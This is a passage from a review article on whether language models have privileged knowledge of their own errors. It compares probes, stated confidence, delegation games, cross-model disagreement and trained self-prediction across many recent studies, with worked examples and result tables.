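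Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can read. Another possible reason for the difference is that the probes made their predictions before the model had written anything. For a factual question the answer comes almost immediately, and the researchers limited responses to 32 tokens. For mathematics they allowed up to 2,048 tokens of working, so a model may make its mistake hundreds of tokens after the probe's prediction. Later hidden states, which the researchers did not test, might contain information about that mistake.

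### Disputed questions become rarer as models improve

The method needs enough disagreements between models to measure a difference of a few hundredths. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are growing more alike, which makes disagreements harder to find. A closely related outside model gives the strictest comparison, but Kim and colleagues found that such models share more errors, so disagreements are even rarer.

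Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, disagreed on only 16 of the 483 financial passages in *FinGREAT*. With 16 questions, the AUROC of a useless score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. A researcher would need nearly 50,000 such passages to get as many disagreements as Gemma and Llama had on TriviaQA (1,588, the fewest of any pair of the smaller models).

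## When two models differ in stated confidence, do they differ in performance?

Most users can't read a model's hidden states, but they can ask the model how sure it is. Some systems ask several models this and send each question to the most confident one, which only helps if that model is also more likely to be right. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this assumption on 20 models from seven developers, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

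They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge whether it can answer a particular question, without attempting it. The definition covers only the part of this ability that a signal shared with other models would not explain. The term is broader than privileged information because it includes a model's knowledge of its own performance profile.

Three of the six benchmarks, SQuAD, MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, mainly test knowledge. SQuAD asks about facts in Wikipedia passages, but the researchers removed the passages. They also removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro. LegalBench asks whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause. The other three benchmarks test reasoning: MathBench (their name for the MATH problems), the harder OmniMath, and SciCode, which consists of scientific programming tasks. Before the model attempted a question, the researchers asked it whether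 it could answer correctly, and it gave a brief explanation and then a yes or a no.

### One difficulty scale with different cut-offs

Two models can answer yes at very different rates and still rank questions by difficulty in the same way. Suppose model A answers yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B to only 20, all of which are among A's 80. The Pearson correlation between their answers is just 0.25. But both models may be using the same ranking, with A answering yes to the easiest 80 questions and B to the easiest 20.

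Tetrachoric correlation is designed to detect this. It assumes that each model assigns every question a hidden, normally distributed score and answers yes if the score is above the model's cut-off. Each model's share of yes answers determines its cut-off. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two models' hidden scores that would produce the observed number of questions to which both answered yes. In the example, it is 1. It would be 0 if both models had answered yes to only 16 questions, the number expected by chance.

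Moran and Whiting computed this for every pair of models and used factor analysis to look for scales that all the models shared. With 20 models, a single factor would account for all the variation in their hidden scores if they used one scale, while each of 20 factors would account for about 5% if their judgements were unrelated.

| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% |
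| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% |
| OmniMath | 36% | 21% |
| MathBench | 25% | 12% |

The researchers shuffled each model's answers across the questions 100 times to see what chance would produce. On SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, the first factor was far larger than in the shuffled data. They conclude that on knowledge questions the models share one difficulty scale and differ mainly in their cut-offs. The cut-off seems to be characteristic of the model, since models that often answered yes on one benchmark tended to do so on others.

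The evidence for a single scale is weaker on LegalBench, where two factors are almost equally large, and SQuAD also has a substantial second factor. Moran and Whiting attribute some of this to a statistical artefact. If a model answers yes to nearly every question, or to almost none, its answers reveal little about how it ranks the questions. Its correlations are then noisy, which can look like a second scale.

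The method's assumptions fail on the reasoning benchmarks. Some factors on SciCode and OmniMath accounted for a negative share of the variation, which is impossible if the hidden scores have the assumed distribution. The researchers treat the factor results for all three reasoning benchmarks as exploratory.

Models can also share a confidence scale that is inaccurate. On SQuAD, a question's position on the confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale computed from the models' actual results. The correlation fell to 0.23 when the researchers excluded questions that nearly all models got right or wrong, or on which nearly all gave the same yes or no. The remaining questions vary less in difficulty, which by itself lowers a correlation, but the shared scale seems most reliable for very easy and very hard questions.

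### Comparing two models question by question

Factor analysis shows how similar the models' judgements are, but not whether the differences between them are informative. To test that, Moran and Whiting use pairwise calibration, which checks whether the model that is more confident about a question also does better on it. This method doesn't depend on hidden scores. The following example is invented.

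| Question | A's judgement | B's judgement | A's answer | B's answer | Confidence, A − B | Performance, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | right | wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | no | yes | wrong | right | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | yes | no | wrong | right | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | right | right | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | no | no | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | yes | no | right | right | +1 | 0 |

Confidence and performance are concordant on questions 1 and 2, where the more confident model did better, and discordant on question 3, where it did worse. A question that is hard for both models, such as question 5, gives a difference of 0 in both columns, so generic difficulty largely cancels out.

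Kendall's tau summarises how closely the last two columns match. It compares the questions two at a time. Of the 15 possible pairs, six have the same order in both columns, two have opposite orders, and seven are tied in at least one column. Each column has 11 pairs that are not tied, so the version that corrects for ties is

tau = (6 − 2) / √(11 × 11) = 0.36

A value of 1 would mean that the columns match perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

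This measure is closely related to the self-prediction advantage. Let AB be the covariance between A's confidence and B's correctness, and define AA, BA and BB the same way. The covariance between the two difference columns is then AA + BB − AB − BA, which is positive only if the models' confidence covaries more with their own correctness than with each other's.

The average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, two models disagreed on a fifth of the questions and each had a private signal about its own success. If the models said yes or no according to that signal, tau would be 0.25 for a signal that was correct 70% of the time, 0.06 for 55% and 0.035 for 53%. The SQuAD value is therefore about what a very weak private signal would produce.

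Moran and Whiting compared the observed values with two kinds of shuffled data. In one, they shuffled both models' judgements and results separately, which removes every relationship and gives an average tau of about 0. The observed values were slightly but significantly higher.

In the other, they kept each model's judgement together with its result but shuffled the questions separately for the two models. This preserves AA and BB but removes AB and BA, so it shows how large tau would be if each model's confidence predicted only its own success. On every benchmark except MathBench, the observed average was well below this level, so one model's confidence was nearly as good a guide to another model's success as to its own.

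#### Differences in overall accuracy

A positive tau can arise without any judgement about particular questions. Suppose that A can answer the easiest 80 of 100 questions and B the easiest 50, and that each outputs yes for exactly the questions it can answer. The models differ in both confidence and performance on questions 51 to 80, and in neither on the rest, so tau is 1. Yet each model needs only the shared difficulty scale and a cut-off that matches its overall ability.

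The researchers therefore looked at pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. As they narrowed the accuracy gap, the average tau fell to about zero on every benchmark except MathBench. A narrower gap leaves fewer pairs, so the estimate is less certain, and it can't exclude an effect as small as the factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found with probes. Still, the result gives little support for choosing between two similarly accurate models by asking each whether it can answer.

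#### More than one yes or no

A single yes or no doesn't show how confident a model is. A model might have a 95% chance of saying yes to one question and a 55% chance of saying yes to another, but at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, it says yes to both. Moran and Whiting tested whether this mattered by asking one or two models per benchmark the same question 20 times at a higher temperature. They used the share of yeses to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and compared the AUROC of this predictor with those of two others.

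| Benchmark | Target model | Its own 20 judgements | Average judgement of all models | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
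| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average judgement of all the models beat the target's own judgements in six of the seven cases and was nearly equal in the seventh. The target may still have some information about itself, since averaging over many models also cancels out their individual mistakes about difficulty. But any such information helped less than what the other models could add about the question.

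The text classifier used simple features of the question and of the model's explanation of its judgement, such as length, digits and words like "maybe". It did better than the model's own judgements in four cases. The researchers infer that the explanations contain information that isn't reflected in the final yes or no. However, the classifier also learned from the target's past results, and on LegalBench it reached 0.662 from the question alone. So some of its lead comes from recognising which questions the target tends to get wrong.

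### The exception in mathematics

On MathBench, tau did not fall when the two models were about equally accurate. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning. The median tau for these pairs was 0.129. Pairs with two reasoning models, or with none, showed no significant effect.

The explanations suggested that this was because the reasoning models often solved a problem when asked only whether they could. The researchers counted a response as an attempted solution if it had at least three of five features: phrases such as "therefore" or "we get", mathematical notation, words for computation such as "simplify", numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. They had no labelled examples to test this rule on, but they checked a sample by hand. The rule flagged a much higher share of responses from the reasoning models than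 from the other models.

Moran and Whiting conclude that the exception reflects computation, not self-knowledge. They point out that the effect disappears when both models can solve the problem while judging it. That part of the argument is less convincing, because if two models each attempted a problem and reported how it went, their confidence should still differ when one succeeded and the other got stuck. The effect may disappear because two reasoning models rarely differ in performance on these problems, or because a model that has made a mistake is as confident as one that hasn't.

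### Does solving the problem first count as self-knowledge?

Working through a question makes a model's stated confidence more informative. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) controlled how much reasoning a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 wrote before giving an answer and a confidence. On 270 questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning and rose to 0.80 within a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

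On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers probably explain little of the change. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found something similar for short factual questions. On one set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but its stated confidence had the higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). They attribute such gains to reasoning models considering alternatives and revisiting their steps, and regard this as a real ability to express confidence.

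Podolak and Verma are more sceptical about where the information in stated confidence comes from. They gave a second model, GPT-4o-mini, only DeepSeek's written reasoning and used the second model to compute an uncertainty score. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence, so GPT-4o-mini could recover almost all of the signal from the written reasoning.

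Whether this is self-knowledge depends on the definition. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A third party can run the model on the problem and read the attempt, so solving the problem first would not qualify as introspection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They accept that a model simulating its own answer may use information that outsiders lack. But they also require the model to represent something about its own states, such as that it is guessing, and attempting the problem doesn't show that it does.

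In practice, the timing matters more. Confidence that comes from attempting a question can help a user decide whether to trust the answer. It is less useful for choosing which model should attempt the question, because one model has already attempted it by then.

### Choosing to answer or delegate

A model may also have information about itself that it does not state. Its training text contains many human descriptions of being sure or unsure, which it can imitate. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore studied models' behavior rather than their statements. It used games based on research with animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

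In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to get as many right answers for the team as possible. The prompt shows 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate answered each correctly. Ackerman had already recorded which of the new questions the model could answer on its own. A model that uses information about its own ability should answer those questions and delegate the others.

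The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual ones. Ackerman used multiple-choice and short-answer versions of both sets.

A model could also succeed by delegating questions that merely look hard. To control for this, Ackerman computed partial correlations, which measure how closely the model's decisions follow its earlier results after removing what other variables can explain. These variables were the question's topic, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters, and either its human difficulty rating (for GPQA) or the type of answer required (for SimpleQA). Where token probabilities were available, he also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

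The partial correlation was significantly above zero for many of the 17 models and tended to be higher for recent ones. But it never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four question sets. A second analysis replaced the earlier results with the entropy of the model's earlier probabilities for the answer options, and this correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

The surface cues often predicted decisions at least as well as the model's earlier results or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the significant cues were linked to delegation in the wrong direction. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers even though they answered these better than average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

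Some of the weak results may reflect habits from training. OpenAI's models, for instance, nearly always preferred to answer questions themselves, with GPT-5 the most extreme case. A possible answer might also compete directly with the option to delegate when the model produces its next token, so Ackerman ran a version in which the model first chose whether to answer and then saw the question again. The effect shrank but generally remained.

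#### Guessing one's own earlier answer

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answers. The prompt repeats a question the model has already answered, omits that answer, and states that it was wrong. A model that can work out its earlier answer should now choose a different one. Because any change in wording can alter an answer, Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, which stated that the answer had been lost in transmission.

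Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, though at best about half as often as they should have. For the multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also checked whether the models could be choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets. Binder and colleagues trained models to do a similar kind of self-prediction, but these models did it without special training. This ability concerns which answer the model gives, not whether the answer is right.

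### How both studies can be right

Ackerman found that models' decisions contain some information about their own success, while Moran and Whiting found that differences between models in stated confidence contain almost none about differences in success. These results are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. In the invented test with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, if a model delegated all the hard questions, its decisions would have a correlation of 0.70 with its results. A second model with the same accuracy on each half could delegate the same questions. The two models' decisions would then never differ, so they could not indicate which model would do better on a given question.

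Ackerman's controls would remove this effect only if they captured what made the questions hard, and they did not include other models' results. The models' estimates of how many people would know the answer are a poor substitute, since ratings of how hard questions are for people barely predict a model's errors. The remaining correlation of up to 0.3 may therefore partly reflect how hard the questions are for models in general.

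Ackerman asked the models how likely they were to be right and found that their replies generally followed surface cues more closely than their decisions in the game did. The decisions were usually more closely related to the entropy of the earlier answers. A study of stated confidence could therefore miss some information that a model uses to make decisions.

A model can also act on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to its errors. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer multiple-choice questions. They altered Gemma 3 27B's hidden states along a direction that separated confident trials from unconfident ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the least confident setting and 7.0% at the most confident. Yet its hidden states just before the answer predicted whether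 that answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59.

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, separated the two more directly by inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning just before it decided whether to use a tool. Across nine open models and two tasks, a sentence expressing doubt led to more tool use than one expressing confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. But only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability to solve the problem alone, 2 points more than if the changes had been chosen at random. Because the researchers supplied the doubt, the experiment doesn't measure how good a model's own doubts are. It does show that a confidence signal can strongly affect a model's decisions without changing them on the right questions.

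## Which of a model's own errors do the scores miss?

A score that follows question difficulty or the popularity of the subject can't detect errors on easy questions about well-known subjects. Scores computed from the model itself often miss these errors too, because a model can produce a false answer in much the same way as a true one.

### False answers from real associations

Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text. Learning this association can lead a model to answer correctly that he worked in Chicago, but also to answer wrongly that he was born there.

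Cheang and colleagues separated errors based on such an association from errors that were not. They used 12,293 prompts that asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then reran the prompts while blocking attention from the person's name, so that the model predicted the next token without using what it had computed about that person. They measured the change in next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and rises as they differ.

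A large change means the answer depended on the name. The researchers set the cut-off at the average change for right answers. They classed wrong answers above it as associated errors and the other wrong answers as unassociated errors. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

The table shows how well several scores separated each kind of error from Llama's right answers. For each kind, the researchers trained the probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 right answers and tested them on 200 of each.

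| Score | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Popularity and the answer's probability have nearly identical results in the last two rows, although popularity is a property of the question and the probability comes from the model. Both detect unassociated errors well but are useless on associated ones. A score based on the consistency of five sampled answers showed a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

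An ordinary test would hide this failure because it would include the two kinds of error in their natural proportions. The answer's probability would then have an overall AUROC of 0.80 (0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86).

The contrast is partly a result of how the errors were labeled. By definition, every associated error depends on the name more than the average right answer does, so a score that measured only this dependence would tend to rate associated errors as safer than right answers. The probes are better evidence because they could have learned any difference between associated errors and right answers in the hidden states, yet the best probe reached only 0.69.

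Associated errors are also more common for popular people, for whom a familiarity score indicates the least risk of error. For the least popular people, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so the associated share of all errors rose from about 1% to 29%.

Cheang and colleagues then tried to train Llama to decline questions it would get wrong while still answering the ones it got right. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new prompts that had led to such errors. But it declined only 28% of prompts that had led to associated errors, no more than the 29.5% it declined of prompts it had originally answered correctly. Training on associated errors themselves raised the rate for new prompts of that kind to only 33%.

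### Retrieving something is not the same as being right

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. Another model may have learned nothing about the person in a question, so an outsider with only the question may be unable to tell whether the target model has anything to recall. The recall signal could therefore count as privileged information without indicating whether the recalled association is correct.

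A retrieval signal predicts errors on average because most errors occur when the model has little to retrieve. It could also produce a self-prediction advantage on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues found such an advantage, which grew through the middle and later layers, and suggested retrieval as the reason. If they are right, the advantage may not extend to associated errors. This remains untested because they did not sort the errors by kind.

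*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how associations in training data affect the scores. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and other attributes, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. A setting called ρ controlled how often a person's surname determined an attribute. At ρ = 0 the surname was uninformative, and at ρ = 0.9 the attribute followed a fixed rule for that surname 90% of the time and was random otherwise. Some scores detected errors well at ρ = 0, but all of them, including probes on the hidden states, became much worse as ρ rose. They also became much worse when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and raised ρ.

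Suppose someone asks such a model about a person who was not in its training text. At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time, so high confidence is reasonable. The model's errors are the exceptions, and nothing it learned indicates which people those are, so even complete information about its own states would not identify them.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger models on SimpleQA. They measured how often the people and things in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. As this overlap increased, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more consistently. They also tested probes and probability scores on two open models, and most of these methods were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. Ni and colleagues similarly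 found that models give higher probabilities to answers that often appear with the subject.

### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy and similar scores depend on a model's answers varying when it is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors where the answers don't vary. For each question, they recorded the model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more. They called the most probable answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 16 answers had the same meaning.

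Self-consistent errors don't seem to disappear as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of inconsistent errors on science questions fell sharply with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues compared scores on the two kinds of error, using equal numbers of each and the same number of right answers. The table shows their AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA. The bottom row adds a probe on another model's hidden states.

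| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the target's states | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probes on the target's and another model's states | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If all the sampled answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, its lowest possible value. A right answer can therefore tie with a self-consistent error but never score lower, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 if the score uses the same samples that were used to identify the errors. The individual AUROCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and the two above 0.5 may come from drawing new samples to compute the score.

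The drop in the other scores is more informative, because the definition doesn't require it. Token probability was close to chance, which suggests the model gave these false answers about as much probability as its true ones. The probe on the target's states did much better, so the states contain some information that is missing from the answers.

Some of that information may be about the question, such as its topic. Cheang and colleagues used only four question templates, so their probes had less of this information to learn, which may be one reason their best probe reached only 0.69 on associated errors. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on one question set and tested it on the other, its average AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.81 to 0.75.

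A model can make an error with high certainty even on a question that it is able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports such errors and finds that the same ones recur across different settings. *HACK* (2025) isolates these cases by first checking that a model consistently answers a direct prompt correctly, then looking for prompts with the same meaning that lead it to a wrong answer. Rewording the question might expose these errors even if sampling more answers to the same wording does not.

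### What another model adds

To get the last row of the table, Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the target's answer, and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. They then combined the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the target's states) + λ × (score from the second model's states)

The weight λ was the value that worked best on a separate set of questions. Four choices of second model were compared on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own states had an AUROC of 0.825.

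| Second model | λ | Second model only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The small models did slightly worse than the target when used alone, but still improved the combined score. Part of the gain could come from averaging two imperfect probes. Averaging can't explain the results for the large models, because each beat the target's own probe when used alone, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weight on the target's states was zero.

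If the target's states had clearly indicated that its answer was false, its own probe could have learned to detect this, and another model's states would have added little. The target more likely lacked information about the world. A larger model can check the answer against facts that the target has not learned, as Qwen did with Llama's answers in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Even a model with complete access to its own states could fail to recognise a false belief if it had learned nothing that contradicted that belief.

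The comparison shows only that this kind of probe did not find the information in the target's states. The information may still be there, and a better probe might narrow the gap.

#### Surprise and disagreement as scores

A second model can help even without a trained probe. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how unlikely the target model's answer was under a second model. They took the exponential of the ordinary length-averaged token-probability score, using the second model's probabilities instead of the target's.

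Over 15 pairs of models on MMLU, checking answers with a second model gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the target's own token probabilities. In one pair, Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B's answers. When only OLMo was wrong, Llama's average surprise was about nine times as high as in the other cases, while OLMo's own entropy hardly changed. But on TriviaQA questions without supporting text, the target's entropy did slightly better than the second model (0.78 against 0.75).

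Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the answers of several models instead. They defined three quantities, where similarity in meaning runs up to 1 for identical answers:

- own variation = 1 − average similarity among the target's answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the target's answers and the other models' answers
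- cross-model term = total uncertainty − own variation

If a target model gives the same false answer every time, its own variation is 0. If that answer's average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.2, the total uncertainty is 0.8, all from the cross-model term.

The researchers tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest own variation, the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Replacing own variation with total uncertainty raised the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on a German-to-English translation task, with ten sampled answers in both cases. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

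However, disagreement alone doesn't identify which model is wrong. If models A and B each give one answer and the answers differ, both get the same disagreement score, even if A is right and B is wrong. With more models, the score flags the unusual answer, which is sometimes the right one.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that the cross-model term worked less well on tasks where different models succeeded on different questions, because a model's correct answer could differ from the other models' wrong ones. The term worked best where models agreed when they were right and gave varied answers when they were wrong. In that situation, disagreement is close to a measure of question difficulty. Much of the information from the other models is therefore about the question and the answer, and it can help catch a confident error without revealing anything about the target's states.

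#### When the second model makes the same mistake

A second model is least useful when it is wrong about the same facts as the target. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA, Gorbett and Jana's surprise score had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers suggest that they had similar knowledge gaps.

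Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for other models, and compared its marks with the true ones. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company as the judge.

How often models' errors overlap depends on how overlap is measured. Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on wrong options on one leaderboard, while Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the lower one includes questions that Llama answered correctly and comes from open questions with many possible wrong answers, whereas the leaderboard's questions had three wrong options.

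Checking a model's answers against those of a near copy adds very little. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-0.6B that stored the model's parameters with 8 bits and with about 6. Disagreement between the two versions had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit version's answer. Reordering the answer options and measuring how much probability the original answer kept worked better, at 0.732. A second answer evidently has to be produced differently, in a way that affects its errors, and for some errors changing the form of the question is enough.

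### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

All these scores might miss confident errors because nobody trained the model to find them. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy and examined what the predictions tracked.

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical exam set MedMCQA, and a set of generated arithmetic problems. The models saw the options and made a prediction before answering. The researchers kept whole categories, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, out of training and tested the models on those.

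They distinguished two properties of a model's answer. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.03. Its consistency is 0.71. Its accuracy is 0.91 if the favoured option is correct and 0.03 if it is not. A prediction that follows consistency will therefore be high in both cases.

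Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this improvement may come from the change of format, because the trained models gave their predictions through an added output rather than in words.

On the medical questions, the trained predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. They were high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. A predictor would produce this pattern if it could detect a strong preference but not whether the preferred option was right. If strong preferences are usually correct, such a predictor does best by predicting high accuracy for all of them.

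On arithmetic, by contrast, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems were multiplications by a single digit, and the training problems included multiplications by larger numbers. The medical test topics were less similar to their training topics. Yax and colleagues therefore suspected that the predictions follow accuracy only on questions similar to the training data.

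Two further results support this. Models trained on arithmetic gave predictions that tracked consistency when tested on MMLU-Pro or the medical questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training questions in an embedding space, the more the prediction tended to match consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, the predictions began to follow consistency early in training. Later they followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics.

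Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state, and tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge, because an observer could also learn the model's performance profile. But the arithmetic result may have another explanation. The training labels depended on which option was correct, so training on 108,000 problems could also have taught the model to work out the right answer and notice when its usual choice differed.

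The researchers also checked whether the predictions followed consistency only because the added output was at the end of the network, next to the answer probabilities. When they moved it to the middle and retrained the models, the predictions still followed consistency, but on arithmetic they no longer followed accuracy much more closely.

Yax and colleagues did not train an outside model to make the same predictions, so their experiment can't show that consistency is privileged information. An outside model might partly predict consistency from the question, since Bao and colleagues found that one model's answers tend to vary more on problems that other models get wrong.

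## How can an evaluation separate the model from the question?

Most of the comparisons so far used different models or different questions. A researcher can also change what one model knows and ask it the same questions again. An uncertainty score that reflects the model's knowledge should fall for facts the model has learned and rise for facts it has lost. If the score reflects only the question, it will stay the same, because neither the wording nor the other models' results have changed.

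### Teaching the model new facts

The AUROC after such a change doesn't show whether the score has moved. Suppose that, in the test with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, a researcher teaches the model the answers to 50 of the hard questions, chosen at random. The model now gets 90% of those 50 right, up from 20%, and nothing else changes. A score that stayed high for every hard question would not have responded to the training, but its AUROC would be 0.72, down from 0.85, which still looks respectable.

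The key comparison is between the taught and untaught hard questions. The researcher chose at random which questions to teach, so nobody could use the wording to tell the two groups apart. If a score is lower on the taught questions than on the untaught ones, the difference must reflect the change in the model.

Few studies have changed a model's knowledge in this way. None of the three described here compared the score with an outside predictor after the change.

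Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe on the hidden states at a subject's name to predict how many questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. For LLaMA-2 7B, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.64, compared with 0.27 for Wikipedia page views. They then fine-tuned the model separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects. Accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the original probe's score rose by 0.18. The subjects' popularity hadn't changed, so it can't explain the rise.

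However, the probe did not detect forgetting. After fine-tuning, the model did worse on other subjects, but their probe scores stayed about the same. For 85 subjects selected because of this mismatch, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while their average probe score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied the hidden states for the subject's name from a middle layer to a much later one, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model had kept the information but its later layers no longer produced it, so the probe was measuring what the model had stored about a subject, which it cannot always use to answer questions.

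The rise for the taught subjects might also simply come from familiarity with their names, since training on text about a person makes the name more familiar to the model whether or not it learns the facts. A researcher could check this by training another copy of the model on text that repeats the names but omits the answers.

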